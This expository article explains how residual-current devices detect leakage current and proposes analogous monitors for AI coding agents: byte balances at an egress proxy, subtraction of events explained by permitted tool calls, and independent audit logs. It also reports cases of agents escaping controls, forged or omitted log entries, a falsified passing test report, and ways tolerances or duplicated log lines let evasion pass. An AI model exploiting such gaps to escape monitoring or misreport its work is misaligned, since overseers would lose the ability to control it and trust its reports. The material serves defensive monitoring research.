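# Residual-current devices, and whether a similar tripwire could stop an AI agent that leaves its permitted channel

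## What a residual-current device does and what an AI agent is permitted to do

A residual-current device (RCD) is a switch that cuts the power to a circuit when the current going out along one wire differs from the current coming back along the other by more than a set amount. A difference means some of the current is taking another route, perhaps through a person who has touched a bare wire. Electricians install RCDs in fuse boxes, wall sockets and extension leads. In North America, an RCD is called a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI).

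An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as editing a file or fetching a web page. The people who run an agent usually let it use only certain files, programs and network addresses, but agents have sometimes gone outside those limits. An RCD detects current on a forbidden route without any information about where that route leads. A monitor with the same property would be useful for agents, since nobody can list in advance every way an agent might leave its permitted channel.

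### Live, neutral and earth

Current flows only around a complete loop, and in a house two wires form that loop. The live wire (also "line" or "hot") is at the supply voltage, 230 volts in Britain and 120 in most North American household wiring. The neutral wire carries the current back and stays close to zero volts because it is connected to the ground. A third wire, called earth or ground, connects the metal casings of appliances to the soil and carries almost no current when the circuit has no fault. Someone who touches the live wire while holding a water tap completes a second loop through their body, the plumbing and the soil back to the supply.

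The current in that second loop depends on the body's resistance. BEAMA's *The RCD Handbook* (2020), a guide from the British electrical manufacturers' trade association, gives about 1,000 ohms for the inside of the body. Dividing 230 volts by that resistance gives a worst-case current of 0.23 amperes, or 230 milliamperes (mA). Skin adds resistance, especially when dry, but even a small current soon burns through its surface.

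Much less than 230 mA can kill. According to a 2009 manual for student electricians from the US health agency CDC, currents above 10 mA can lock the muscles so that the victim cannot let go, and about 30 mA usually stops breathing. Above 75 mA the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a rapid, useless quivering that causes death within minutes. BEAMA says fibrillation is a danger at a lower current, 40 mA, if the current continues. Duration matters as much as size. By CDC's figures, 100 mA for three seconds is as dangerous as 900 mA for 0.03 seconds.

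A fuse is a strip of metal that melts when too much current passes through it, and an ordinary circuit breaker does the same job with a resettable switch. Both exist mainly to stop wires from overheating. OpenStax's *Electrical Safety*, a chapter of a physics textbook, treats this thermal hazard and the shock hazard as separate dangers. One device cannot deal with both. According to CDC, a typical fuse or breaker opens at no less than 15 amperes, which is 500 times the current that stops a person's breathing.

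A 2,000-watt kettle on a 230-volt supply draws 8.7 amperes. If someone touches a bare live wire on the same circuit with one hand while holding a tap with the other, the current in the live wire rises to 8.93 amperes. A 15-ampere breaker stays closed, as it would if someone had switched on a lamp. A more sensitive fuse would not help, because one that melted at 30 mA could not supply even a seven-watt bulb.

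An RCD on the same circuit would open at once. The live wire carries 8.93 amperes out, the neutral wire brings 8.70 back, and the missing 0.23 amperes is far above the trip level. The kettle's own current appears on both sides and cancels. Engineers call the difference the residual current. It is the sum, at each instant, of the currents in all the conductors that supply the circuit, counting outgoing current as positive and returning current as negative. In a healthy circuit it is zero. The rated residual current, IΔn, is the value at which the device must trip, and 30 mA is a common rating for protecting people. American devices are more sensitive. *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, from the US workplace regulator OSHA, gives a trip level of about 5 mA and a response in as little as one fortieth of a second.

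BEAMA explains the principle with a central heating system. If one flow meter is on the pipe leaving the boiler and another is on the pipe returning to it, a difference between their readings reveals a leak anywhere in the house. In an RCD, a ring-shaped current transformer around the wires compares the outgoing and returning current in the same way.

An RCD shortens a shock but does not prevent it. Because the shock can still injure or kill, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends RCDs only as a secondary means of reducing the risk. Insulation comes first, to keep people away from live metal. Earthing deals with a live wire that comes loose inside a metal casing, because the earth wire offers such an easy path that the current is normally large enough to blow the fuse. The RCD is there for when current flows through a person.

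### A coding agent with one folder and two hosts

An AI agent works in a loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software takes a user's input, and the model generates either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software executes, for instance to run a command. The result of the tool call goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* stresses that the model does the reasoning, while the software around it, known as the harness, runs the commands and manages permissions.

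Suppose a developer asks such an agent to repair a failing test. The developer lets it write only to the project folder and contact only two hosts (named computers on a network): the company's code server and a public library of software packages. Those tools, that folder and those two hosts are the agent's sanctioned channel. The first tool call reads the test. Later calls run it, edit a file, install a missing package and run the test again. A longer job can involve far more steps; OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

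Two barriers keep this agent inside its channel. The first is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the operating system blocks any write outside the project folder. The second is an egress proxy, a relay that all network traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist of two hosts and drops traffic to any other.

Suppose the package the agent installs contains a script that tries to contact a third host. The model never requested that connection, and it appears in no tool call. The proxy still blocks the connection if its rules cover programs started by other programs, as OpenAI documents for the destination rules in Codex.

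The example is close to real practice. In an account of how its staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) published sample settings with one writable folder, one forbidden domain and an allowlist of two entries, one of which covers every address under openai.com. Any unfamiliar domain requires approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both file and network restrictions are needed. Without network restrictions, an agent hijacked by malicious text can still send secrets out, and without file restrictions, it may tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

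Real channels are also less clearly bounded than the one in the example. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a sandbox that is off until the user turns it on and that covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. Permissions can also change during a job, since Claude Code may prompt the user to approve a new domain when a command first needs it. A monitor of such an agent therefore needs an up-to-date list of what is permitted, whereas an RCD needs no such list because the wiring of a house does not change while appliances are running.

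The agent's work leaves two records. The trajectory is the agent software's own log of reasoning, actions and results. The system-level record comes from the operating system or the network and lists programs started, files opened and hosts contacted. According to OpenAI, ordinary security logs show that a process started or that something attempted a connection, while the agent's logs help explain why. In the example, the trajectory contains a request to install a package, and the system-level record contains an attempt to reach a third host. That attempt is an unexplained effect, meaning an event that no permitted tool call accounts for, because the permission to install packages covered only two other hosts.

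### The question

Can a device outside the agent detect that an action took a route other than the permitted one, and stop it in time?

"Outside" means the device does not depend on the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the same condition, recommending that developers build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with.

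An RCD detects faults, which sets it apart from barriers such as sandboxes and allowlists. Those barriers belong to what Anthropic calls containment, which limits what an agent is able to do, and they correspond to the insulation on a wire. An RCD is for when the insulation has failed. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) classes sandboxes and network isolation as structural safeguards, checks before an action as preventive, monitoring during or after it as detective, and steps such as ending the session as corrective. An RCD combines detection and correction in one mechanism, with no person in between. For agents, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes a broader form of automated monitoring that either halts the agent or passes the case to a human.

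How quickly a cutoff must act is fairly well defined for protecting a human heart, but much less so for software. Partnership on AI ties the urgency partly to whether anyone can undo the action, since a payment or a deleted record may be irreversible, unlike an edit in a test environment. Present practice is slow compared with a residual-current device. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

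The comparison turns on four parts of the device.

| Part | In an RCD | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the device compares | Current out and current back | Permitted tool calls and the events in the system-level record |
| Trip level | A set difference, often 30 mA | The number or gravity of unexplained effects that triggers a stop |
| Switch | Contacts that cut the power | Software that pauses the agent, closes its network access or withdraws its credentials |
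| What the device misses | A shock to a person who touches live and neutral together | Harm done entirely through permitted tools and hosts |

### Other things called circuit breakers

The name "circuit breaker" already has several meanings, and three of them are easy to confuse with the idea here.

An overcurrent breaker, the ordinary kind in a fuse box, responds to how much current flows, not where it goes. BEAMA warns that a plain RCD gives no protection against overloads and needs a fuse or breaker alongside it, though manufacturers also sell devices that combine an RCD with a breaker. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an overcurrent breaker is a rate limit. *Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) gives the example of an agent that normally makes five requests an hour to other software and suddenly makes 500. A rate limit would catch that agent, but not one that made a single request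 to a forbidden host.

In programming, a "circuit breaker" is code that stops calls to a failing service. *Circuit Breakers Aren't Optional for Agentic AI*, by the blogger debmalya84, describes a program that stops sending traffic to the service, gives it time to recover, and then tries again. The purpose is to protect an overloaded system, and the blocked calls are usually legitimate.

The third meaning dates from 2024, when Andy Zou and colleagues gave the name to a training method. The method alters a model so that internal representations (patterns of activity inside the network) that would lead to harmful output become harmless or incoherent. It does not compare records of what an agent did or disconnect anything.

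A search found no earlier writer who compared an RCD with a monitor of AI agents. The nearest metaphor is in Epinomy's *Grounding the Circuit*, an essay that uses house wiring as a metaphor for language models. In the essay, grounding stands for connecting a model to reliable databases, and breakers stand for safety limits that cut in near dangerous conditions. Those breakers are closer to overcurrent protection than to a comparison of two currents. Bouzoukas comes closer in engineering terms, with a proxy that intercepts every request an agent makes and "tripwires" that can halt the agent when it breaks a rule or departs from its usual pattern. Those tripwires check the agent's requests and responses for signs of trouble, whereas an RCD compares two quantities that should be equal.

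## How the device detects current that does not return

An RCD's current transformer, which engineers call a core-balance transformer, is a ring of easily magnetised metal. The circuit's live and neutral wires both run through the ring.

### The ring and the balance law

A current in a wire produces a magnetic field that circles the wire. At any instant the live and neutral currents flow in opposite directions, so their fields run opposite ways around the ring. The fields cancel when the currents are equal, but if some of the current returns by another route, the live wire's field is slightly stronger and the difference magnetises the ring.

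Mains electricity is alternating current (AC), which in Europe goes through 50 cycles a second, so the surplus magnetism keeps reversing. A second coil, wound on the ring, turns that changing magnetism into a small voltage. The voltage drives a current through a relay, an electrically operated latch, which releases the switch.

The underlying rule is Kirchhoff's current law: as much current flows out of any junction as flows into it. Electrical Installation Guide's *Description of RCDs*, a page of an online engineering reference, applies it to the currents that pass through the ring. With iL for the live current, iN for the neutral current and iΔ for the residual current:

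iL + iN = iΔ

Three relations lead from the residual current to the voltage in the coil. Czapp, Tariq and Cieslik (2022), in *Behavior of Residual Current Devices at Earth Fault Currents with DC Component*, set them out in a model of the sensor. For wires that pass once through the ring, and leaving out the small current in the coil, they reduce to:

H = iΔ / l

Φ = μ × H × A

e = N × dΦ/dt

H is the strength of the magnetic field and l is the distance around the ring. Φ is the flux, or total magnetism in the ring, which depends on the metal's permeability μ (how readily it magnetises) and the ring's cross-section A. The voltage e depends on the number of turns in the coil, N, and how fast the flux changes, so a constant flux produces no voltage, however large it is.

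Even a changing flux induces only a tiny voltage. Suppose the ring measures 6 cm around, has a cross-section of half a square centimetre and is 100,000 times as permeable as empty space, which is at the low end of the range that *Residual current protective device for circuits of distorted earth fault currents* (Tariq, 2024) lists for the alloys in common RCD cores. A residual current of 30 mA at 50 cycles a second then induces about one thousandth of a volt in each turn of the coil. According to Tariq, a 30 mA device can deliver only a fraction of a milliwatt to its relay. The choice of metal matters so much because many RCDs have no other power to trip the switch.

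The balance law holds for any number of wires. Factories and larger buildings usually receive three live wires, whose alternating currents peak one after another. All three pass through the ring together with the neutral:

iL1 + iL2 + iL3 + iN = iΔ

Suppose each of the three live wires supplies an identical heater whose current peaks at 10 A. When the first wire carries 10 A outwards, the other two each carry 5 A back, the neutral carries nothing, and the sum is zero. If someone turns the third heater off, the neutral carries that 5 A back instead and the sum is still zero. If the installer had left the neutral outside the ring, the sum would now be 5 A and the device would trip at once, even though the circuit is healthy.

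Czapp (2020) notes in *Testing Sensitivity of A-Type Residual Current Devices to Earth Fault Currents* that the earth wire must stay outside the ring. During a fault, this wire may carry the missing current back to the supply. If it ran through the ring, its field would cancel the surplus and the switch would stay closed.

### A heater, a person and 115 to 230 missing milliamperes

Suppose an electric heater draws 10 A from a 230-volt supply, and someone standing on a damp floor touches a live terminal. If the person's body resistance is 1,000 ohms, as in the kettle example, 230 mA flows through them; if it is 2,000 ohms, 115 mA does. The live wire then carries between 10.115 and 10.230 A, while the neutral carries 10 A. The difference is roughly four to eight times the rating of a 30 mA device.

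In the ring, the heater's 10 A cancels before anything measures it, and only the difference reaches the coil. Two separate meters would be a poor way to find that difference, so BEAMA's picture of two flow meters on a boiler is misleading in this respect. An ammeter with an error of 1 per cent could be wrong by 100 mA at this load, so a pair could disagree by 200 mA on a healthy circuit. *Residual current devices (RCDs)*, a white paper from the electrical equipment maker ABB, gives the same reason for measuring the imbalance directly: the device must respond to milliamperes while the wires carry amperes.

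The route of the missing current does not affect the measurement. The current might return through the floor, a radiator, a water pipe or the building's steel frame. None of these passes through the ring, so the device measures the same difference between outgoing and returning current. It also works without an earth wire. ABB describes a case in which an appliance's insulation has failed and its earth connection has broken. A person who touches the casing becomes the only path to the ground, and the RCD still cuts the power.

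Electricity companies used this property before RCDs became safety devices. According to ABB, they used early RCD designs to catch customers who took current from the live wire and returned it through the soil, bypassing the meter. The companies could tell that current was missing without finding the buried connection.

The device cannot distinguish between causes of the remainder. A damp heating element that leaks 30 mA to its earthed casing has the same effect on the ring as a person carrying 30 mA to earth, so such leaks are one source of unwanted trips. Current that passes through a person from live to neutral leaves no remainder, so the device does not detect it.

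### The older breaker that monitored one path

Many older installations had a different device, the voltage-operated earth-leakage breaker. Its coil was connected between the appliances' metal casings and a rod in the ground. If a live wire touched a casing, the casing's voltage rose, and at around 50 volts the coil opened the switch.

This worked for the fault its designers expected. But if someone standing on the ground touched a bare live wire, the current went through the body into the soil without reaching the coil, and the breaker stayed closed. A break in the wire to the earth rod disabled the breaker entirely. A water pipe touching a casing could also carry part of a fault current around the coil, so it took a larger fault to trip the breaker. The designers had to know the current's path in advance and put the coil there. A rule that checks an AI agent for one known kind of escape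 has the same weakness.

Tariq traces the idea of adding up the currents to a German patent of 1928 for a device that would trip within a tenth of a second at a residual current of 10 to 50 mA. Engineers of the time could hardly build one, because old wiring leaked too much current and suitable components were not available. The first commercial RCD appeared in 1949, but it and other early models were rated at 1 A or 3 A, far too high to protect a person from shock. ABB dates its first high-sensitivity device to 1956.

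In one respect the voltage-operated breaker was better than the transformer that replaced it: it could respond to direct current.

### Why steady current induces nothing

Direct current (DC) flows in one direction, like the current from a battery, and smooth DC also keeps a constant strength. If 100 mA of smooth DC leaks to earth, it magnetises the ring, but the coil produces no voltage because the flux does not change. Ring sensors in particle accelerators have the same limit. *Concepts Rookie Book* (2025), a manual on accelerators, explains that a beam induces a signal in such a ring if its particles travel in separate bunches, but not if they are evenly spread.

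This mattered little when household appliances were mostly heaters, lamps and simple motors. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars work with DC, and electronic converters now connect them to the mains. Many of these converters have no transformer to isolate the DC side from the mains, so a fault on the DC side can send DC through the RCD to earth.

The moment a direct current starts is an exception, because the flux jumps from zero to a new level. Czapp and colleagues tested whether that single jump could trip ordinary 30 mA devices. They switched on direct currents of 15 to 600 mA, three times in each direction. They published results for four of the nine devices of the common Type A design. One tripped at every current from 30 mA upwards and another from 60 mA. A third needed 150 mA, and the fourth needed 60 or 90 mA depending on the direction of the current.

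Those results are better than the standards require, and a person who touches a live part does cause a sudden jump in current. But if the jump fails to trip the switch, the steady current that follows won't trip it either, because a steady current induces no signal in the sensor. A leak that grows slowly as insulation decays may never produce a large enough jump. Two devices of another design, Type F, did not trip even at 600 mA. Manufacturers build Type F devices to ignore surges of up to 10 milliseconds to avoid unwanted trips, and the sudden start of a direct current affects the sensor like a surge.

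### How direct current can disable the sensor

A direct current can also prevent the device from detecting an ordinary AC fault. The metal of the ring can hold only a limited amount of magnetism. As it approaches that limit, called saturation, even a large increase in the magnetic field adds very little flux. NICEIC's *RCDs and the effects of hysteresis*, an article from a British certification body for electricians, describes how a standing direct current pushes the ring towards saturation. When an AC fault then occurs, its field rises and falls as usual, but the flux barely changes, so the coil produces little or no voltage. The trade name for this is "RCD blinding". Some makers of test instruments once saturated the core on purpose, to stop the RCD from tripping during other measurements.

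This can happen without a fault, because some car chargers, solar inverters and motor controllers leak a little DC to earth in normal use. Electrical Installation Guide's *RCDs selection in presence of DC earth leakage currents* works through a case with two RCDs, one feeding the other. The downstream device is a Type B, a more expensive design that detects DC. The product standard allows a Type B rated at 30 mA to pass up to 60 mA of smooth DC without tripping, since that much DC is not considered dangerous. That current also flows through the upstream device. If the upstream device is a Type A, its standard guarantees correct operation only up to 6 mA of DC.

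In a house, the downstream device might protect a car charger and the upstream one the whole building. A harmless leak at the charger could then stop the upstream device from protecting someone who touches a live wire in the kitchen, where the circuit has no other RCD. The guide's simplest remedy is to install Type B devices in both positions. A cheaper one is to connect the charger's circuit alongside the upstream RCD instead of behind it, so that little or none of the leakage passes through it.

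The 6 mA limit is a guaranteed minimum, and many devices tolerate much more. Czapp and colleagues passed a constant DC through three 30 mA Type A devices and slowly raised an AC current until each one tripped. The trip current rose as the DC increased. With 30 mA of DC, all three still tripped at or below 30 mA of AC. With 60 mA, the amount in the guide's example, only one did. Devices rated at 100 and 300 mA stayed within their limits even with 150 mA of DC. An upstream RCD with one of these ratings is therefore less likely to fail, but it is too insensitive to protect people from direct contact.

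### Types AC, A, F and B

International standards sort RCDs into four types according to the shape of the residual current, or waveform, that they must detect.

| Type | Residual currents it must detect | Smooth DC it must tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Smoothly alternating current at mains frequency | None |
| A | As Type AC, plus pulsating DC | 6 mA |
| F | As Type A, plus mixed frequencies from equipment on a single-phase supply | 10 mA |
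| B | As Type F, plus alternating current up to 1,000 cycles a second and smooth DC | Detects it |

Pulsating DC, which rises and falls but never reverses, comes from equipment that lets through only one half of each AC cycle. The ring's response depends on how much magnetism it keeps when the current drops to zero. According to NICEIC, the metal in a Type AC core keeps a large share, so the ring is still magnetised when the next pulse arrives, and that pulse adds little flux. Type A cores use a magnetically softer metal that loses most of its magnetism between pulses, so every pulse causes a large change in flux.

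Czapp and colleagues applied pulsating current, with various amounts of smooth DC flowing in the same direction, to two Type AC devices rated at 30 mA. One never tripped. The other needed as much as 2.3 A to trip, 77 times its rating, when the smooth DC was 150 mA. In a test on a 300 mA Type A device, the two currents flowed in opposite directions, and the smooth DC made the device more sensitive because the combined current reversed in each cycle.

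Type AC devices remain in wide use because they are cheap, and Czapp and colleagues report that many countries install almost nothing else. But Germany and Denmark require at least Type A in some or all installations, according to Czapp, and ABB reports that Australia's wiring rules have excluded Type AC from new shock protection since April 2023. Rules for car charging are less settled. *Residual current devices in electric vehicles charging installations* points out that one regulation requires an RCD at every charging point without specifying the type. The German standards body DIN has published a draft standard, *Residual direct current detecting device (RDC-DD)* (2026), for a separate DC detector that installers can pair with a Type A or Type F device in a car charger. DIN opened the draft for comment until the end of September 2026.

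To detect a constant flux, a Type B device adds a changing one. Tariq describes models with two rings, an ordinary transformer for alternating and pulsating current and a separate sensor for smooth DC. Vacuumschmelze's *Cores for reliable detection of AC & DC Residual Currents* explains that in a fluxgate, one common sensor, a circuit drives the ring in and out of saturation in alternating directions. With no residual current, the two halves of the cycle match. A direct residual current adds to the magnetism in one direction and subtracts from it in the other, so the ring saturates slightly sooner one way. Texas Instruments (2022) describes a common circuit that measures this difference in timing.

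The fluxgate needs a power supply, unlike a plain transformer, which can run on the fault current alone. If that supply fails, a Type B device can no longer detect DC, although the live wire may still be dangerous. Tariq built a prototype with a backup battery for such failures and reports that it tripped on residual currents from smooth DC to AC at 40,000 cycles a second.

### Distorted currents from power electronics

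High-frequency alternating currents cause a different problem. A variable-speed motor drive, like those in modern pumps, lifts and washing machines, switches its output on and off thousands of times a second. If a person touches that output, the current through their body has components at the frequency that turns the motor and also at the switching frequency and its multiples.

A faster change in current often does not help the device detect it, even though the induced voltage depends on how quickly the flux changes. When Czapp raised the frequency from 50 to 1,000 cycles a second, a factor of 20, the voltage in a Type A sensor rose only about 14 times, because the metal is harder to magnetise at high frequency. The relay's opposition to current also grows with frequency, so a given voltage drives less current through it.

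Czapp then reproduced the fault currents of a motor drive and applied them to two Type A devices rated at 30 mA. At full motor speed, both tripped within their rating. At very low speed, where the high-frequency share is largest, one tripped only at 320 mA, more than the 230 mA that flowed through the person in the heater example. The other did not trip even when Czapp raised the current above 3 A, a hundred times its rating.

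These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because the heart tolerates more current at higher frequencies. Slangen, Lustenhouwer and colleagues (2021) allowed for this when they tested five RCDs in *The Effects of High-Frequency Residual Currents*. By the international standard they cite, it takes seven times as much current at 500 cycles a second to pose the same danger as at 50, which would put the limit for a 30 mA device at 210 mA. Their Type A device needed 2,100 mA to trip at 500 cycles a second, ten times that limit. Their 30 mA Type B device tripped at every frequency they tried, up to 150,000 cycles a second, but between 100 and 400 it also needed more than the safe limit.

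The most worrying result in the Eindhoven tests concerns ordinary 50-cycle faults, because the heart tolerates less current at 50 cycles than at high frequency. Slangen and colleagues ran a constant 800 mA leakage through each device, at high frequencies that did not trip it, and then slowly added a 50-cycle current. A 30 mA Type A device that normally tripped within its rating needed up to 76 mA of 50-cycle current to trip, and a Type AC device needed up to 58 mA. Both are well above the level that usually stops a person's breathing. The test represents a severe case, since a few household appliances leak far less than 800 mA.

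Distortion can also make an RCD trip too early. Dimmers and similar controls cut out part of each cycle, which leaves short, high peaks, and the relay responds more to the current's peak than to its average strength. With a heavily cut waveform, one of Czapp's 300 mA devices tripped at about 100 mA instead of its usual 220 mA. *Characteristic leakage current of household devices* (2023) reports that even the normal leakage of household equipment has an important effect on when RCDs trip, and suggests that the standards may need to change. The balance law applies to currents of any waveform. The errors arise in the metal ring and the relay, which convert the remainder into a trip accurately only for the waveforms they were designed for.

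## What a monitor of an AI agent could compare

An RCD works because two currents must be equal in a healthy circuit. A similar monitor for an AI agent needs two records that must agree while the agent stays inside its permitted channel. The monitor could compare the number of bytes leaving the agent's sandbox with the number reaching the approved proxy. It could also compare a list of everything that happened on the computer with the events that the agent's permitted tool calls account for. The byte comparison is much closer to an RCD, but it covers only the network. The event comparison also covers files and programs, but someone has to decide what each permission includes.

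### Bytes sent and bytes received

Suppose the coding agent described earlier can reach the outside world only through its egress proxy. Every byte that leaves the sandbox's network interface, the point where the computer passes data to the network, should then arrive at the proxy. Let B be the number of bytes the interface sends, P the bytes of content in the proxy's log, and O the known overhead. The remainder, R, corresponds to the residual current:

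R = B − P − O

The overhead is mostly headers, which are the addressing information on each packet of data, and packets the computer resends because the first copy got lost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent sends 2,000,000 bytes of content through the proxy in 1,370 packets, each with 54 bytes of headers. Ten packets of 1,514 bytes each get lost, and the computer resends them. Meanwhile, a gap in the sandbox lets a script send a 3,000-byte file straight to another host in three packets.

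| | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Sent by the interface | 2,092,282 |
| Content in the proxy's log | 2,000,000 |
| Headers on 1,370 packets | 73,980 |
| Ten packets sent a second time | 15,140 |
| Remainder | 3,162 |

The remainder is the file plus its headers. The subtraction finds it without any information about where the file went or what it contained.

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such balances hold in practice by comparing traffic counters in two large production networks over two weeks. In one of them, the traffic entering and leaving a router agreed to within 0.21 per cent for 95 per cent of routers. Counters at opposite ends of a link agreed to within 4 per cent for 95 per cent of links. Predictions of each link's traffic, based on reported demand and the routers' forwarding tables, were off by up to 15.3 per cent for the same share of links. Lost packets,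 packets still in transit and unsynchronised clocks explain some of these differences, and routes that changed during a measurement explain much of the prediction error. The balance becomes less exact as the two measuring points move apart and as the comparison relies more on inference.

CrossCheck detects faulty data sent to the software that controls a network, not intruders. It treats two counts within 5 per cent of each other as equal. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (2026) reports a program that finds the same router balance from counters alone, with a tolerance of 2 per cent. These tolerances are far too coarse to detect a leak of secrets. In the illustration, 5 per cent of the traffic is 100,000 bytes, more than 30 times the size of the stolen file. Even a tolerance of 0.21 per cent, or 4,200 bytes, would hide the file.

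Comparing totals has the same problem as using two separate ammeters. A traffic monitor could avoid it by matching each packet that left the interface with one at the proxy. Matched packets cancel out however many there are, as the large currents do in an RCD's ring, leaving only the unmatched ones.

Two records of the same messages can agree exactly. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents 84 times in networks whose only exit was a logging proxy. They then retrieved the AI provider's own copies of all 708 calls the agents had made to its model. Every copy matched the proxy's log byte for byte, and no connection by any other route succeeded.

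The balance is reliable only if its assumptions hold. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) describes conservation of flow as the rule that a network element must either absorb an input or send it on, possibly modified. The paper examines WATCHERS, an algorithm that used this rule to detect misbehaving routers, and shows that an attacker could defeat it because it did not sufficiently verify its assumptions. A proxy that compresses data or answers some requests from its own store raises the same problem, since what it sends on no longer equals what it received. It is therefore safer to compare traffic at the interface with what the proxy received than with what it sent on.

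A more basic difference between data and current is that a program can create and copy its own bytes, and send them without receiving any back. All the current in a house comes from the supply through the ring, so a leak anywhere beyond the ring leaves a gap in the return. Traffic through a second network interface that nobody counts leaves no gap in the first interface's total, so the counters have to cover every exit. Even then, a secret sent through the proxy to an approved host adds the same amount to both counts, much as a shock from live to neutral leaves the two currents in an RCD equal.

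### Subtracting the events that have an explanation

A script that deletes a user's photographs need not send a single packet. To detect it, a monitor needs the system-level record.

Let E be the set of events in that record during a job. Let c₁ to cₙ be the permitted tool calls, and let A(c) be the set of events that a call c accounts for. The unexplained effects, U, are the events that remain after removing everything the permitted calls account for:

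U = E \ (A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … ∪ A(cₙ))

The backslash means "without", and ∪ joins sets together. The monitor would trip if U contained any event, or any event above a chosen level of gravity. For the coding agent, whose newly installed package contains a script that tries to reach a third host, the subtraction might look like this:

| Event in the system-level record | Permitted tool call that accounts for it |
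|---|---|
| The test program starts | Run the tests |
| The test program reads 200 source files | Run the tests |
| One file in the project folder changes | Edit the file |
| The installer contacts the package library | Install the package |
| A script in the package contacts a third host | None |

The right-hand column is the harder one to fill in. A tool call accounts for an event only if the call caused the event and the permission behind the call covers it. The call to install the package caused the connection to the third host, because the script would not have run without it. But no permission covered that host, so the connection remains in U. If causing an event were enough to account for it, U would be empty and the monitor would not trip.

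Errors in A can cause misses or unwanted trips. If the monitor attributes too many events to a call, forbidden ones drop out of U and are missed. If it attributes too few, or mistakes another program's activity for the agent's, ordinary events remain in U and cause an unwanted trip. An RCD avoids this problem because it compares total currents and doesn't need to match each returning electron to an outgoing one.

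An engineer also cannot simply write down A in advance. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent checking a bibliography for invented references. In a single action, the agent ran a few lines of code that connected to one website 35 times to look up seven titles. Three runs of that job with the same model all succeeded, but only one contacted general search engines.

The researchers measured this variation across 77 tasks, running each three times and comparing the programs, files and hosts in the records. On their scale, 1 means two runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 means they had none in common. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of a task averaged 0.60. When the researchers replaced some of the runs with runs of a very different task, the average fell to 0.30. The pattern of events is therefore distinctive enough to tell one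 task from another, but a monitor that used an earlier run as a template would find many unexplained effects in a good run.

### Why the records need different authors

The trajectory is a convenient source for one side of the subtraction because it already lists the tool calls. However, the agent's own software, which is the process under audit, writes the trajectory and keeps it in files that the agent's tools can modify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that in an ordinary operating system, the kernel (the core of the system) writes the audit trail. All three agent programs tested in the paper accepted a forged entry when they resumed a session.

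Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that an agent's own log can never establish that the agent complied with a policy. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval, and logged them. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both histories. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "complied" would be wrong for the second history and "violated" would be wrong for the first. Digital signatures do not help, because they protect only the entries in the log. The proof assumes that the agent may leave out entries but does not invent them.

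A second record can reveal actions missing from the agent's own log. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The unmatched email might mean that the agent sent an email outside its logged path, that the log lost an entry, or that a person used the same account. Zhao and colleagues reach no verdict on it until another record identifies the sender. An RCD can't identify the cause of a current imbalance either, but it cuts the power anyway, which suits a safety switch better than an audit.

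Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on real agent software. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. So they built a second record. One part logs every message between the agent's software and the model, and the other logs every program started and every file changed. They then checked the software's own log against this record for missing or invented entries.

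In the 84 runs behind the proxy, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for invented entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for missing entries also revealed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of its 28 runs. Nobody had planted this fault, and the logs looked complete.

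The researchers also asked a model to defeat the comparison by adding invented entries to logs. Entries with new wording never passed, but 35 entries that repeated a genuine sentence from the log did, because the check tested only whether a matching message existed. A revised check matched each message to only one entry, and the model failed in all 50 further attempts. The revised check compares counts instead of sets, as an RCD does. This works for messages because each should produce one log entry, but it would not work directly for the events in E, where a single permitted tool call may properly produce 35 connections.

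In another experiment, Dai and colleagues altered the software to report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. The two records of messages then agreed but were both wrong. The record of programs still contained the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this code exposed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A monitor that compares only messages between the agent and its software can miss a false report that appears in both records, which is a reason to include effects on the computer.

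The comparison in *Hearsay* is a true balance, since a message either passed between the software and the model or did not. But it tests only whether the log is accurate, so it would show no discrepancy if an agent did something forbidden and logged it correctly.

### Tracing an event to a request

Several recent systems try to identify which of the model's requests caused an event. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a "semantic gap" between the intent in the agent's log and the actions in the system-level record. When a command starts other programs, the agent's log doesn't show what those programs do.

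AgentSight records both sides from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs attach to the encryption library the agent uses to contact its model, and copy the text before encryption or after decryption. Others record program launches, file openings and network connections. A filter keeps only what comes from the agent or from programs it started, directly or through other programs.

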